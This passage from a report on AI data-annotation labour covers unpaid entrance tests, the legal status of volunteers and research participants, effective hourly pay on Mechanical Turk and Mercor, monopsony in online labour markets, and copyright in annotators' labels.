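If the 40 pairs come from a client's live project and 2,000 people take the test, the vendor gets 80,000 rankings from 4,000 hours of work, which would have cost it $100,000 at $25 an hour. This is an immediate advantage, and the test in *Glatt* would probably lead to the same result, because the applicants learn little and do work that the vendor would otherwise pay for. Mixing ten known pairs with thirty live ones wouldn't help the vendor much, since it needs only the ten to judge the applicant. Applicants would have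 difficulty proving their case, because they can rarely see where the pairs came from or what happened to their answers.

The timing of the test also matters. In *Johnson v. WinCo Foods* (2022), a federal appeals court applying California law held that people who took a compulsory drug test before starting a job were not yet employees. A genuine entrance test can therefore be unpaid even if the job that follows is employment. An employee who has worked for a vendor for six months and must pass a new test before each project has a stronger claim to be paid for it, because that test is part of the job.

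### Paid volunteers in Britain

A volunteer in Britain has no "worker" rights without a contract. Organisations have often argued that their volunteers have no contract because there is no mutual obligation: the organisation need not offer work and the volunteer need not accept it. *Maritime and Coastguard Agency v Groom* (2026) largely rules out that argument where volunteers can claim payment for their time.

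Martin Groom had been a coastguard rescue officer for 35 years when the coastguard agency dismissed him in 2020. He wanted a union representative at his appeal hearing, which he was entitled to only if he was a worker rather than a volunteer. The agency's documents consistently called the officers volunteers. Officers agreed to attend a reasonable share of call-outs but could turn down any particular one. They could claim hourly payment for call-outs and training, though some never did.

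The Court of Appeal found that a contract arose each time an officer attended an activity for which he could claim payment. Australian Emergency Law's *UK coastguard rescue officers are workers not volunteers* (2026) quotes the main passages. While on duty, the officer had to follow reasonable instructions, and the agency had to pay if he made a claim. This was enough mutual obligation, even if neither side owed the other anything between call-outs. Old Square Chambers' *Court of Appeal handed down judgment in Maritime and Coastguard Agency* (2026) presents the ruling as further reducing the importance of mutual obligation as a barrier to worker status, though the chambers' barristers acted for Groom and have reason to stress how far the ruling reaches.

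The purpose of the payment was important because an organisation can refund a train fare without turning a volunteer into a worker. The coastguard payment compensated the officer for disruption to their personal life and job, and the judges treated that as pay for time. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith also reasoned that, without a contract, the agency could refuse a claim and the officer would have no right to the money, which he found "completely unsustainable".

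A charity in Leeds might ask people to record sentences in Punjabi. If it pays only their bus fares, they are almost certainly volunteers. If it lets them claim £5 for each hour of recording and tells them how to do the work, they are probably workers for that hour, even if they never come back. They could then be entitled to the minimum wage, so a small thank-you payment may expose the charity to more risk than no payment at all.

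The coastguard agency first responded by telling officers in June 2026 that it would stop paying them from September and cover only their expenses. Marine Industry News' *MCA faces mounting questions over coastguard volunteer payments* describes accusations that ministers and officials had misled MPs about whether the ruling required this change. The ruling did not require it. The transport minister Keir Mather later told Parliament that the agency could comply either by restoring the volunteer model or by treating the officers as workers (Practical Boat Owner, *Win for coastguard as pay cut paused*, 2026).

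He halted the plan on 16 July after a campaign collected more than 120,000 signatures. In October the Maritime and Coastguard Agency recognised the GMB union, according to its *MCA and GMB sign Recognition Agreement for Coastguard Rescue Officers* (2026). The officers are paid £12.21 an hour, according to UK Parliament's *Rescue Services* (2026). This is 50p below the adult minimum wage that has applied since April 2026, so the ruling may still bring them a rise. A data project that lost a similar case could also decide to pay nothing, and its contributors would find it harder to organise against the change because they may never have met.

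### AOL's community leaders and Google's reCAPTCHA

AOL, once the largest internet provider in the United States, relied on thousands of volunteer "community leaders" in the 1990s to host chat rooms, help new users and remove offensive messages. AOL trained them, scheduled shifts, set minimum hours and asked for reports on their work. It promised them free or discounted access in return. A standard account cost $21.95 a month in 1999, so a leader who worked four hours a week received the equivalent of about $1.27 an hour, when the federal minimum wage was $5.15.

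Former leaders sued that year in *Hallissey v. America Online*. After *Alamo*, their free accounts looked like wages in another form, and their shifts and reports looked like supervision, though many had surely joined for companionship and fun, as AOL maintained. A judge refused to dismiss the case in 2006, and AOL later settled for $15 million without any court deciding whether the leaders were employees. The leaders got free access and some standing among other users, but AOL gained most, because they kept order in a service it sold to subscribers. AOL did not release their work as a dataset, so there was no open licence that might have given them a share in it.

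Unpaid bloggers for the *Huffington Post* also sued AOL, but with less success. AOL bought the site for $315 million in 2011, and the bloggers claimed part of the price, arguing that their writing had made the site valuable. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2012. The site had offered them exposure but no money, and they had received what it offered. Unlike the community leaders, who worked shifts, the bloggers had also chosen what to write and when.

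Most people who contributed to reCAPTCHA did not think of themselves as working. The program showed website visitors two distorted words. The program already had the answer to the first and used it to check that the visitor was human. The second came from a scanned book or newspaper that software had failed to read, and once enough visitors typed the same answer, the program accepted it as the transcription. Von Ahn and colleagues (2008) reported in *reCAPTCHA* that people deciphered more than 440 million words in the first year, equivalent to about 17,600 books. Google bought the system in 2009 and used it to transcribe its scanned books and photographs of house numbers for its maps.

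Gabriela Rojas-Lozano typed the two words of a reCAPTCHA test to open a Gmail account. In *Rojas-Lozano v. Google*, she argued that Google had obtained her labour by deception and profited from it. She sued under consumer protection law and for unjust enrichment, so the court did not have to decide whether she was an employee. It dismissed the case in 2016. The judge did not believe that a reasonable person who knew Google profited from the second word would have refused to type it, and thought a free email account was worth more than a few seconds of typing.

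That seems right for any single user, but at only five seconds a word, users together spent over 600,000 hours transcribing the first year's 440 million words. American wage law has no good way to deal with this total, because it applies to one person's work for one employer, and each user's share was worth about a cent. Google promised users only entry to the site they wanted. It put the transcriptions into its own products and did not offer them to the public under an open licence.

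### Volunteer datasets and their licences

Common Voice, which the non-profit Mozilla started in 2017, is probably the best-known open dataset built by volunteers. Some volunteers read short sentences aloud, and others vote on whether each recording matches its text. The dataset contains more than 30,000 hours of speech in over 100 languages. Mozilla promises contributors that their recordings will help make speech technology more widely available, including in languages that companies neglect. It releases the recordings under CC0, a waiver by which contributors give up their copyright as far as the law allows.

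Under CC0 anyone can use the recordings, including a student building a Welsh dictation tool and a large company that would otherwise have paid for the data. The chipmaker Nvidia put $1.5 million into the project in 2021, which suggests that the recordings have commercial value. The funding does not make the volunteers Nvidia's employees, because they work for a non-profit with a public purpose and choose how much to record.

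People who download Common Voice from the official source must agree not to identify the speakers. This gives contributors limited protection, because someone who gets a copy elsewhere may never have agreed to it. Mozilla can leave a recording out of future releases at the speaker's request, but it can't recall copies that others already hold.

Volunteers have also produced the kinds of prompts, answers and ratings that vendors now pay for. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf and colleagues (2023) gathered more than 161,000 messages from over 13,500 volunteers, who also rated one another's contributions. The German non-profit LAION organised the project and released the data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The contributors wanted an open alternative to ChatGPT, and the data could be used to train one.

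Aya is a harder case because Cohere For AI, the non-profit lab that ran it, is the research arm of Cohere, a company that sells language models. About 3,000 people from 119 countries took part. *Aya Dataset* (Singh et al., 2024) describes about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, which fluent speakers wrote or corrected. Contributors were told that the data would be open and appeared on public leaderboards, and some became co-authors of the research.

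Cohere published the dataset under Apache 2.0, as promised. Speakers of languages such as Yoruba and Sinhala gained training data that had barely existed before, and Cohere gained data, research and a good deal of goodwill. It released the first Aya model under the same licence, but later models in the series have a licence that forbids commercial use. Volunteers can therefore use the dataset commercially, but they need Cohere's permission to use the later models that way.

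American wage law would not cover most Aya contributors because they worked outside the United States. For those inside it, the Labor Department's view that people may not volunteer for for-profit companies is a concern, and calling part of a company non-profit doesn't settle who received the work. But contributors expected no pay and chose their own hours, which makes the project far less legally risky than AOL's volunteer program. Offering free credits for Cohere's products in exchange for a weekly quota would have increased the risk. The International Labour Organization's Convention 193 would not help these volunteers because it covers only paid platform work.

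A restricted licence can also honour what volunteers want. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days. It declined to release the recordings openly because it feared that large foreign companies would profit from them and sell the language back to its speakers. Under its licence, projects may use the data only if they benefit Māori people. This gives contributors more influence over who gains from their work, but outside researchers can't simply download the recordings.

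### When an annotator is a research subject

Universities also use annotators, often from the same platforms as companies. In the United States, whether annotators count as human research subjects depends on the Common Rule, the federal regulation that protects such subjects. The rule applies to research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities extend it to their other studies. It usually does not apply to work that an AI laboratory funds itself.

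Under the rule, a human subject is a living person *about whom* a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with the person and analysing the results or by using identifiable private information. The rule also applies only to research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. A ranking task used only to improve a product would normally not qualify as research.

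Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, show that whether an annotator is a human subject can depend on whether the researchers are studying information about the annotator. Suppose a university pays a teacher to mark which of two summaries is more accurate. If the researchers study only the summaries, she is not a subject, because the information comes from her but is about the summaries. If they also analyse whether teachers judge more strictly than lawyers, she is a subject, because her answers are then used as information about her.

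Researchers often change their question after collecting the data. Kaushik, Lipton and London point out that this opens a loophole. For example, one team could collect labels together with each annotator's age and politics, study only the labels, and publish all the data without names. A second team could then download the data and study how politics affects the labelling of insults. The first team would not have studied the annotators, and the second would not have interacted with them or hold private information that identifies them. Possibly neither study would need an ethics review, although a single team doing both would have to request one.

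In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) found that only about 2 percent of the language technology papers they examined that used crowdworkers mentioned review by an ethics board. Some of the others may not have needed review. But labeling hundreds of violent threats can harm a worker even if the study is not about her, and a worker ID in a published file can sometimes be traced to a name. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that the rule on human subjects did not anticipate online crowdwork, and they want researchers to assess such risks even when it is unclear whether workers meet the definition of a subject.

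That seems the better practice, though it doesn't require treating every annotator as a research subject. A full consent process for someone who draws boxes around bicycles would take up her time and give her very little protection. The case for review is much stronger if the material is disturbing, the researchers record personal details, or they plan to publish data for others to analyse. An ethics board can decide that a low-risk study is exempt from most of the rule, as many simple surveys are.

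### What consent and withdrawal add

An annotator can work under a labour contract without learning much about the purpose of the work. Where the Common Rule's consent requirements apply, a researcher must tell participants beforehand why the study is taking place, what they will do, how long it will take and what risks are foreseeable. The researcher must also explain how their records will be protected and whom to contact with questions or about an injury. A vendor can ask a contractor to give up many legal claims, but a researcher may not put such a waiver in a consent form.

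A contractor can usually leave a task halfway through, but may lose the payment for it and sometimes access to later work. A research participant, by contrast, can withdraw at any time without penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. If a one-hour study pays $20, an ethics board will often expect someone who stops after 30 minutes to receive about $10, although the regulation doesn't set a formula.

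When a participant withdraws, federal guidance generally allows researchers to keep and analyse the data they have already collected. If they have already trained a model on the data, removing one participant's influence is very difficult. A consent form can promise more, for instance that participants may have their recordings deleted if they ask by a certain date. That promise is most useful if the date comes before publication.

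Consent does not guarantee fair pay. The Common Rule sets no minimum wage and gives participants no right of their own to sue. A company also cannot avoid wage law by calling a job a study. Prolific, which began by recruiting people for academic research and now also recruits them for AI developers, still calls them participants. The same person could answer a psychologist's questionnaire and later rank a chatbot's answers, but only the questionnaire is likely to make her a research subject.

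The table compares the usual position in the United States. One person can fall into two columns, for example as an employee who is also the subject of a study.

| | Employee | Contractor | Volunteer | Research participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the minimum wage | Whatever the contract provides | None, apart from expenses and, at public bodies, small fees or benefits | Whatever the study offers, which may be nothing |
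| Default ownership of original work | The employer, if the work is part of the job | The contractor, until a written agreement transfers it | The volunteer, subject to any licence or waiver | The participant, unless the consent form or another agreement changes this |
| Information owed | Mainly about pay and hours; rarely about end use | Mostly what the contract promises | Little beyond the project's own terms and privacy law | Purpose, procedures, risks and confidentiality, unless the study is exempt |
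| Freedom to stop | Can resign and keep wages already earned | Depends on the contract; may lose pay for unfinished tasks | At any time, but others keep the copies they have | At any time without penalty, but researchers may keep earlier data |
| Remedy | A wage claim to a labour agency or court | A contract claim, or a misclassification claim | A wage claim if the work was really employment; otherwise very little | A complaint to the ethics board or federal regulator; no right to sue under the Common Rule |

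## Working out what the work really pays

An advertised rate of $25 an hour usually applies only to the hours a vendor pays for. The annotator may also spend time on training, entrance tests, waiting for tasks and work that the vendor rejects. Effective hourly pay is total earnings divided by all hours, paid and unpaid, so an annotator can compare it with a shop wage or the legal minimum.

### The formula

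Effective hourly pay is the money an annotator keeps, divided by all the time the work took:

**(payments received − fees and costs − extra tax) ÷ (accepted + rejected + training + waiting + searching hours)**

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted work | Time on tasks that the vendor or requester pays for | 20 hours at $25 |
| Rejected work | Time on finished tasks that bring in nothing, and on tasks that expire or break halfway | 2 hours |
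| Unpaid training | Onboarding, reading guidelines and taking qualification tests | 5 hours |
| Waiting | Time at the computer, ready to work, while there are no tasks | 3 hours |
| Searching | Time spent looking through listings and applying for projects | None |
| Fees and costs | Charges for withdrawing or converting money, and any equipment or software | None |
| Extra tax | Payroll tax that a contractor pays and an employee does not | Left out at first |

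The annotator in this example receives $500 for 30 hours, or $16.67 an hour. That is 23 cents below California's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90 (California Department of Industrial Relations, *California’s minimum wage set to increase to $16.90 per hour*, 2025). The minimum will rise to $17.40 on 1 January 2027.

Only an employee could claim the minimum wage, and the claim would be worth far more than 23 cents an hour. California doesn't let employers meet the minimum by averaging pay across all hours worked, so if all ten extra hours counted as working time, the employer would owe at least $169 for them on top of the $500. Total pay would then be at least $22.30 an hour. Whether training and tests count as working time depends on the rules for trainees and applicants.

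Tax and fees lower the contractor's hourly pay further. An American contractor owes about $32 in extra payroll tax on $500. Subtracting that and a $10 transfer fee leaves about $15.25 an hour. Income tax can be left out if this figure is compared with another job's wage before income tax.

An annotator can quickly estimate real hourly pay by dividing the advertised rate by one plus the number of unpaid hours per paid hour. The example has half an unpaid hour for each paid hour, so a $25 rate becomes $25 ÷ 1.5, or $16.67. At $25, an annotator falls below California's minimum wage once unpaid time exceeds about 29 minutes per paid hour. At $100, that would take almost five unpaid hours per paid hour. A well-paid expert is therefore unlikely to end up below the minimum wage, but can lose more money to unpaid time. The ten unpaid hours in the example would reduce a $100 rate to $66.67.

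Effective pay also depends on the length of the project, because most training happens only once. Suppose the annotator in the example got 200 paid hours instead of 20, with waiting and rejected work increasing in proportion. The five hours of training would then make little difference, and effective pay would rise to $19.61 an hour.

Annotators can rarely be sure of a long project. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes Katya, a former journalist who came to Mercor through an advert for writing work from $45 an hour. She was interviewed by an AI system, signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had liked the pay and was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat.

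Her effective hourly pay for those two days may have been quite good. The formula leaves out days when an annotator has no work and is free to do something else, so it should be shown alongside income per month. The line between waiting and free time is not always clear. Having to sit at the screen to catch a task within minutes counts as waiting, but checking for email after dinner probably doesn't. An hour spent waiting on two platforms at the same time counts as one hour.

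### Mechanical Turk, 2014 to 2017

The most detailed measurements of unpaid time come from Amazon's now-closed platform, Mechanical Turk. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) analysed the logs of 2,676 workers who had installed a browser plugin. The plugin recorded when workers accepted each of 3.8 million tasks, when they submitted or abandoned it, and how much it paid.

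Turning these logs into hourly pay was harder than it sounds. Many workers accepted several tasks at once to reserve them and then did them one by one, so the recorded times overlapped. Hara and colleagues tried three methods:

| How they counted the time | Median worker's hourly pay |
|---|---|
| From accepting each task to submitting it or giving it up, overlaps included | $1.77 |
| The same, with overlapping tasks merged | $2.11 |
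| Merged, plus gaps of up to a minute between tasks | $1.99 |

The choice of method hardly matters to the result. About 4 percent of workers earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Most of the unpaid time went on tasks that workers started and then gave up, or "returned" in Amazon's term. Workers spent about 98,000 hours on submitted tasks and 46,000 on returned ones. The logs don't show why people returned tasks, but possible reasons include unclear instructions, a broken page or fear of rejection. Gaps between tasks added some 4,600 hours. Rejected work took up 0.7 percent of the time on tasks with a known outcome, though Hara and colleagues knew the outcome of fewer than a third of tasks.

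The figure for returned tasks may be too high. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds and the average more than six minutes, so a small number of long tasks make up much of the total. Some of those were perhaps browser tabs that people had left open. The figure for gaps is probably too low, because it doesn't include the time of a worker who searched for ten minutes between two tasks.

Even excluding unpaid time, median pay was only $3.31 an hour among tasks that paid anything. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more work, and one requester posted more than 400,000 of the recorded tasks. Pay also depended on the type of task. The median was $10.30 an hour for evaluating videos and $1.24 for transcribing data.

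Workers chose whether to install the plugin, and the most experienced may not have done so, so the sample could understate what skilled, regular workers earned. Hara and colleagues also had no information about where workers lived, and two dollars an hour buys much more in rural India than in Ohio.

### American data workers in 2025

The Alphabet Workers Union, which belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour, and the median number of paid hours was 29 a week. Over a full year, that would come to $22,620.

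About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Thirty percent said they were paid for this time. Someone who earned the median wage, worked the median number of paid hours and waited another eight hours unpaid would make $11.76 an hour, counting all those hours.

Contractors had a higher median wage than part-time employees ($20.50 versus $14.60) but did more unpaid work. Fifty-six percent of contractors said they were not paid for training, compared with 10 percent of full-time employees. Across the whole sample, 53 percent were not paid for qualification tests. A former Outlier worker described passing such a test and then getting no work from the project.

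Time limits can also create unpaid work within a paid task. A rater at Telus, an outsourcing firm that works for Google, gave the example of a video with a five-minute allowance. If he needed ten minutes to check it, he was paid for only five. That cuts an hourly rate of $14 to an effective $7.

The union distributed the survey through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, and it is campaigning for higher pay at some of the same companies. Some of the groups in the survey are also tiny, and the contractors' median comes from 21 people. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective pay, and about 16 of them believed it had been below the minimum wage at some point. The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and training are common in the American industry, but it can't show how common they are among all annotators.

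### Other countries

John, who was about to begin a doctorate in literature in Brighton, England, signed up with Outlier in December 2024 for $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that after three months he had done about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. Counting the training, he earned about $11.25 an hour, well below the minimum.

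Scale AI, which owns Outlier, told AFP that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. John's case shows how this could be true of the advertised rate while annotators earned less than the minimum. But AlgorithmWatch found British job adverts from Outlier with rates below the minimum wage even before unpaid time is counted.

AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 data workers on four continents. Counting all their hours, one Outlier worker in Portugal estimated her pay at about $4 an hour and one in Germany at $7. These figures are self-reported and the reporters were looking for cases of underpayment, so the estimates are useful mainly for showing that the problem extends to wealthy countries.

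Larger studies suggest that between a quarter and a third of working time is often unpaid. Platform workers in poorer countries who were interviewed for a 2022 study cited by AlgorithmWatch worked an average of 22.7 hours a week, 7.8 of them unpaid. According to TIME, Fairwork, which scores platforms on their working conditions, surveyed 250 workers on five platforms that AI companies commonly used in 2023. The workers spent 26.8 percent of their time on unpaid activities such as searching for tasks and taking tests, and earned an average of $2.15 an hour once that time was included.

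Even without any unpaid time, those workers would have earned only about $2.94 an hour, so low rates were the main problem. Low rates were also the main problem for the employees in Kenya whom the outsourcing firm Sama paid to read violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Their take-home pay was as low as $1.32 an hour, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Paying annotators for training would help John much more than it would have helped them.

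### Advertised rates in December 2026

Listings for expert work are in a different range. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. A job board publishes a broader and more current picture in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. It gives the median advertised rate on each platform, and the differences between platforms are large:

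| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

For roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one in the same category of work. The widest gap was in the category combining law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median was $300 and Volga Partners' was $24. But the categories are so broad that one platform may be looking for heart surgeons and another for people who have worked in a clinic's billing office, so the gap probably isn't entirely due to different pay for the same job.

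The rate card is based on advertised rates, so it doesn't show what annotators actually earn. It counts each listing once, regardless of how many people it hires or how many hours it provides. A $24 project may hire hundreds of people in a day, but it counts the same as a $300 specialist listing that can stay open for weeks because few people qualify. The rates also leave out unpaid time. An annotator who works two unpaid hours for every paid one would make $100 an hour from the $300 listing and $8 from the $24 one.

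A high hourly rate may also come with very few hours. Mercor's contracts paid an average of $90 an hour in late 2025, according to *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025). The company's contractors averaged roughly $50 a day at the time, which would take only about 33 minutes to earn at that rate.

### Mercor's move from Musen to Nova

On 11 November 2025, Mercor told contractors on a project called Musen that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". They had been analysing videos from Instagram and Facebook for $21 an hour. Mercor soon offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. One contractor who moved told reporters that the tasks were nearly identical. According to Futurism, the client was Meta and about 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak.

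Mercor said in an email that Nova would offer "greater earning stability and consistent access to work". Mercor's head of communications called the contractors' claims inaccurate but gave no details. Foody, the chief executive, said the company had always described Musen as temporary. Some contractors had expected Musen to last at least until the end of the year.

The company's explanation could make sense. Contractors had reported pauses and cuts to their promised hours on Musen. If they spent more than about 19 minutes waiting for each paid hour on Musen, and no time waiting on Nova, they would earn more per hour of their time on Nova at $16 than on Musen at $21. But someone with 20 paid hours a week on Musen would need more than 26 on Nova to earn the same weekly income. Mercor could have settled the question by guaranteeing a number of hours, but Ngo reports no such guarantee.

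Nova's rate was also below California's minimum wage for employees, which was $16.50 an hour in 2025. Even with steady work, effective pay could not have exceeded $16 an hour. Mercor could offer thousands of people a 24 percent pay cut and expect many to accept, which suggests that they had few better options.

### Why pay can stay low when buyers compete

Pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk stayed at around $2 an hour, even though the site seemed close to a simple competitive market, where an employer who pays too little loses its workers to a rival. The site had thousands of requesters, and nothing stopped a worker from switching to another task. Economists explain such cases through monopsony power, a buyer's power to pay less because few workers would leave over a lower wage.

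The key quantity is the labour-supply elasticity facing a single buyer, *e*, which is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when that buyer raises pay by 1 percent. A 10 percent raise attracts roughly 50 percent more workers if *e* is 5, but only 1 percent more if *e* is 0.1.

Suppose a completed task is worth *p* to the buyer, who pays every worker the same amount *w*. With a constant elasticity, the number of people who accept is A·wᵉ, where A stands for the size of the crowd. The buyer's profit is the gain on each task times the number of tasks:

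profit = (p − w) × A·wᵉ

The most profitable wage is the point at which a small raise no longer increases profit. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives:

e·(p − w)·A·wᵉ⁻¹ − A·wᵉ = 0

The first part is what the buyer gains from extra workers, and the second is the cost of paying the raise to everybody. Dividing both by A·wᵉ⁻¹ leaves e·(p − w) = w, and so:

**w = p × e ÷ (1 + e)**

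The buyer pays 83 percent of what the work is worth when the elasticity is 5, half when it is 1, and about 9 percent when it is 0.1.

An example shows why the last figure is so low. Each task is worth $1 to a requester, who pays 9 cents per task and gets 100 workers to do one each. Raising the pay to 9.9 cents would attract about one more worker, and the requester would make 90 cents on that worker's task. But it would also have to pay the other 100 workers an extra 0.9 cents each, or 90 cents in total. The requester would gain nothing from the raise, so it keeps the pay at 9 cents.

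In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) used two different methods to estimate that the labor supply elasticity on Mechanical Turk was around 0.1.

The first method compared how quickly workers took up about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. Better-paid tasks may also be harder or longer, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore used a program to predict each batch's pay and time to completion from the task's description and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted were completed only slightly faster than predicted, with an elasticity of about 0.08, according to Dube and colleagues' 2018 working paper.

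The second method drew on five experiments in which researchers varied pay at random. In one, they invited 1,800 workers to classify an Amazon review as positive or negative, with 600 people at each level of pay. At 3 cents, 357 accepted, compared with 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. Raising pay by two-thirds, from 3 cents to 5, drew only 4 percent more workers, a difference small enough to be chance. The average elasticity across the five experiments, weighted by their precision, was 0.14.

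Because the two methods agree, it is hard to doubt that pay had little effect on whether people took a task. The estimate that wages were 9 percent of the work's value is less certain. It assumes that requesters know what the work is worth and set the most profitable wage, and nobody measured the value directly. An academic who pays $10 an hour out of fairness doesn't fit the model. The working paper's own figure is "less than 20%" because its formula combines the elasticity for attracting workers with the one for keeping them.

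Having many buyers did not solve the problem, partly because the tasks were varied. One worker likes surveys and another hates transcription, so each buyer has some people who will take its tasks even if another pays slightly more. Dube and colleagues' *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) notes that when these preferences are strong enough, large gaps between pay and the value of the work can persist no matter how many buyers join.

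Workers also couldn't tell which tasks paid best. Mechanical Turk listed the reward for each task, but workers couldn't sort tasks by effective hourly pay. They had to guess how long each task would take and whether the requester would approve their work. A requester who offers a better deal gains few workers if they can't recognise it. Publishing effective hourly pay could therefore raise *e* and, through it, wages.

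Requesters who can wait also have an advantage. If a requester can leave a task on the site for a week, it loses little when a worker refuses today, because someone else may accept tomorrow. In the model, this lowers the wage below the level in the simple formula. A laboratory that needs 10,000 rankings by Friday has less of this advantage.

### Why experts may be different

The Mechanical Turk estimates come from short tasks that mostly paid between a few cents and about a dollar and needed no special training. A practising lawyer has much better alternatives. She can compare one vendor's offer of $60 an hour with another's of $120, and go back to her clients if both are poor.

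In the formula, *e* measures how supply responds to one buyer's pay, so it can be high even when the total number of experts is fixed. If only 50 topologists in the world can write a certain kind of problem, doubling their pay everywhere would hardly increase the supply in the short run, but a single vendor that doubled its pay might attract most of the 50 from its competitors. Scarcity alone doesn't make *e* high, because it would be low if only one vendor wanted topologists.

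Mercor's finances fit a much higher elasticity than 0.1. At 0.1, a profit-maximising Mercor would pass on only 9 cents of each dollar, but its contractors receive about two thirds of what clients pay. If the client's price were the full value of the work and Mercor had no other costs, the formula would imply an elasticity of 2. Mercor's costs for recruiting and for checking work suggest that the true figure is higher, but clients may value the data at more than they pay, in which case annotators receive a smaller share of its value.

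After the cut from $21 to $16, Nova would have lost less than 3 percent of its workers if the elasticity were 0.1, and about 42 percent if it were 2. Ngo doesn't report how many contractors accepted the new rate, but that number would be a better guide to Mercor's power over that group than average pay is.

Many highly educated annotators don't have the job options a lawyer has. bianet describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find jobs. One annotator with a doctorate told the Communications Workers of America that her employer recruited biologists as experts, then gave them the same work as people without degrees. Annotators in this position may be almost as reluctant to refuse a low rate as workers on Mechanical Turk.

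Expert vendors can also negotiate individually, whereas the formula assumes that everyone gets the same pay. A vendor might offer $300 to a surgeon with a full practice and $40 to an unemployed doctor for similar work, so a single elasticity for "experts" means little. A vendor could estimate its own elasticity by offering half of a suitable group $40 an hour and the other half $44. If 50 percent accepted the lower offer and 55 percent the higher one, *e* would be about 1.

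### What flexibility is worth

Many annotators would rather improve these jobs than leave them. In the American survey, respondents valued working from home and choosing their hours, and 34 percent reported having a disability. A contractor on Google projects had given up a job on a campus after catching Covid three times. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter played or napped, because childcare would have made an outside job pointless.

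Flexibility is worth money to her. Suppose a local job pays $18 an hour for an eight-hour day but requires an hour of travel and $60 of childcare. She would keep $84 for nine hours, or $9.33 an hour. Annotating from home at an effective $16.67 an hour would leave her much better off, even though the local job's hourly wage is higher.

But the freedom to choose one's hours is worth less when no work is available. In the survey, 85 percent said their employers expected them to be on call when there were no tasks. Krista Pawloski, who worked on Mechanical Turk in Michigan, recalled leaving computers on and starting at 3 a.m. because good tasks disappeared so quickly. An Outlier worker in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that emails announced new tasks at around 1 a.m. and that the tasks were all gone by morning. Katya's second offer from Mercor gave her 45 minutes to join an onboarding call on a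 Sunday evening. She had just lost a project, and she accepted.

Mira Wallis, who studies data workers in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch that flexibility is a compromise people are willing to make. She found that many still struggled to combine care work with platform work at home, but one woman, after listing all the difficulties, added that at least she was free.

Workers' preference for flexibility doesn't fully explain low pay. Letting a remote annotator log on at noon instead of nine costs a vendor very little, so if vendors competed strongly for annotators, they would bid pay up towards the value of the work and still offer flexible hours. The preference can lower pay by drawing more people into the trade and can also strengthen a vendor's monopsony power. The mother in Pennsylvania can't easily find other paid work for an hour at nap time, so she is less likely to leave over a lower rate.

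## Who owns the labels and other work

Copyright usually protects an example answer or a tax problem that an annotator writes, but probably not her choice of the better of two answers. Unless she is an employee, she owns the copyright in what she writes until she signs a contract that transfers it. Platforms' standard terms therefore tend to transfer all rights in an annotator's work, even though some of those rights may not exist.

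### What copyright protects

In the leading American case on lists of data, Rural Telephone, a small company in Kansas, refused to license its phone book listings to Feist, which published directories for larger areas. Feist used them anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to catch copying.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Rural in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), holding that copyright covers only work that originates with its author and shows at least a little creativity, however much effort it took. Facts don't qualify because people discover them rather than create them. A collection of facts can qualify if somebody selected or arranged them in an original way, but the protection is "thin", so a competitor may still copy the facts as long as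 it doesn't copy the original selection or arrangement.

Copyright is unlikely to protect a label such as "pedestrian" on a figure in a photograph, because the label records a fact in a word that any competent annotator would choose. It probably doesn't protect outlines either, although they take more skill. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a federal appeals court considered digital models of cars that had each taken a company's staff 80 to 100 hours to make. The court found no copyright because the staff were trying to reproduce the cars' shapes exactly. An annotator who outlines a tumour has the same aim, so their claim to authorship weakens as the outline becomes more accurate.

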